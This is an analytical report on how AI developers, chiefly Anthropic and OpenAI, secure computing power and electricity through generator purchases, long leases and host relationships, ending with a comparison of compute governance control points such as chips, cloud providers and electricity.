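Anthropic recently secured a place in the queue for generators by taking over another company's orders. It took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio company, for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is $2,000 per kilowatt, at the top of the price range for gas engines a year earlier. If Anthropic keeps the same proportion of spare generators as OpenAI's Shackelford campus, the generators could support about 1 GW of IT power, or 7% of the 14.8 GW.

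The generators still need a site, an air permit and a gas supply, so *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) overstates the purchase in presenting it as securing "power autonomy". The orders are valuable because many projects want the same machines. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers, more than twice the 75 GW of firm equipment orders that SemiAnalysis found in September.

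Anthropic also takes on power costs through its landlords. Some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years, with prices that rise every year and payments due even if it doesn't use the capacity. It must also cover uncapped fuel costs. It guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's contract to buy power.

The fuel risk is fairly small. A 1 GW gas plant running constantly at 38% efficiency burns about 79 million MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a year. If gas rose by $5 per MMBtu, the plant's fuel would cost about $400 million more a year, or 2% of what a gigawatt of B200s could earn in rent. The length of the agreements is a bigger risk. Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom for five years, so a 20-year power agreement will outlast several generations of chips.

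OpenAI has invested in one of its landlords, SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds data centers and power plants. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into the company in January 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing, and plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for it (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 MW of computing should open in 2028. OpenAI will pay only for completed capacity, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, so SB Energy would lose rent if the power plant were late, though OpenAI would still have to find computing elsewhere.

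### Control of the model and its users

A host that evicts a developer normally has no right to run the developer's model. It loses the rent and needs a new use for the building. SpaceX would lose a great deal by evicting Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

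Some hosts have rights to a developer's models. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so withholding the weights gives OpenAI much less protection against Microsoft than against a host without such rights.

A developer that controls its model can also decide who gets scarce computing power. It can limit subscribers' use, raise prices, slow down free accounts or postpone research. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with its first SpaceX deal, which suggests that a shortage of computing power had been holding the limits down.

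A power shortage can therefore give developers leverage over their own customers. Customers can switch to another developer's model, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has the most leverage over them when its competitors are also short of computing.

### Google as its own host

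Google owns many of the data centers where Gemini runs, so no outside landlord can evict it from them. When computing capacity is short, Google's executives decide how to divide it among Gemini, older products such as search, and cloud customers.

Google still depends on utilities, TSMC and governments, and owning buildings gives it more to lose if a government turns hostile. Anthropic has little property of its own at risk. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases that had not yet started totaled $321.4 billion.

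Anthropic's main hosts build competing models, a problem Google doesn't have. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its use of their clouds, Forlini reports. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting part of the site to Anthropic, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison.

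These hosts also have reasons to treat Anthropic well, since all three sell access to Claude and have invested in Anthropic. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and may invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing, it would hurt its investment and lose a customer worth more than $100 billion.

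Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and has partners run them in dedicated buildings. This removes the rival cloud company, but Anthropic still needs a landlord and a power supplier.

### Long commitments and other companies' credit

Anthropic gives up flexibility to secure its alternatives. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. The company can manage the payments if revenue keeps growing quickly, but it would still owe them if growth stopped.

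AIStockWire uses a narrower count of $671.5 billion and classes $441.7 billion of it as non-cancelable. Anthropic can move its work out of a site covered by a non-cancelable contract, but it may have to pay for both the empty capacity and the replacement. In return, long contracts can protect it from price increases. Anthropic can also end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

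Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much more flexible. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can give 90 days' notice to end them, starting in January 2027 for the first agreement and in March for the second. Cape Fear Advisors expects this to be the first capacity that Anthropic gives up when cheaper computing arrives. But SpaceX could end the agreements first, perhaps to train its own models, and much of Anthropic's replacement capacity may not be ready by then.

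About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting a permit, or are in contracts that a party can already terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. Several suppliers need loans to buy the chips they have promised, so a fall in lending could leave Anthropic without the computing capacity it has contracted for.

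Chip companies help with this problem by lending their credit. Epoch AI identified roughly $35 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic. Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Nvidia is supporting the financing of the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss. The campus will use only Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI has secured its own power supply there but has become more dependent on Nvidia.

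### Data centers in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the grid by putting data centers in orbit, where solar panels can get nearly constant sunlight. The idea was still experimental in 2026. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

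The cost of computing in orbit depends heavily on launch prices. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, roughly the ratio for SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,000 metric tons. Launching them would cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $4 billion at the $200 that Google's researchers thought possible by the mid-2030s. The lower figure is less than the roughly $5 billion per gigawatt that an off-grid gas plant costs, but it doesn't include building the satellites, which might last only five years.

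An orbital data center would avoid county zoning boards and local utilities. Its owner would still need a government license and a launch company, and the largest launch company, SpaceX, develops competing AI models.

### Which part of the supply chain is easiest to control

Researchers who study compute governance, the use of computing power to regulate AI, have mostly focused on chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued that computing is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips, regulators can count them, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Electricity use helps regulators find large data centers, but the supply of electricity is far less concentrated than the supply of chips.

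| Control point | Who controls it | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | New factories for leading chips | Takes years to have much effect |
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia and TSMC, under government export rules | Growth in computing | Existing chips keep working, and buyers can smuggle more |
| Cloud services | Mainly five hyperscalers | One customer's access | The customer may have another cloud |
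| Electricity | Many utilities, plant owners and governments | All computing at one site | Affects harmless and dangerous uses alike |
| Model weights | The developer | Authorized use of one model | Stolen copies can run elsewhere |

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues made the case for regulating AI through cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A cloud company can check who its customers are, keep records of their computing use and close the accounts of those who break the rules. These controls are more precise than cutting a building's power, and they still work after a government has allowed the company to buy the chips.

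Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risks, and that the relationship between the two is changing. Her criticism applies mainly to rules based on a fixed threshold. A government could still restrict chips, but it would need other evidence to decide which models or uses were dangerous. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

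Cloud companies are most useful as a check when they are independent of the developer. Google would be supervising itself if regulators relied on its cloud division to monitor Gemini. Anthropic Direct could weaken this check by moving work from the large clouds to dedicated buildings, unless regulators put similar duties on those buildings' operators.
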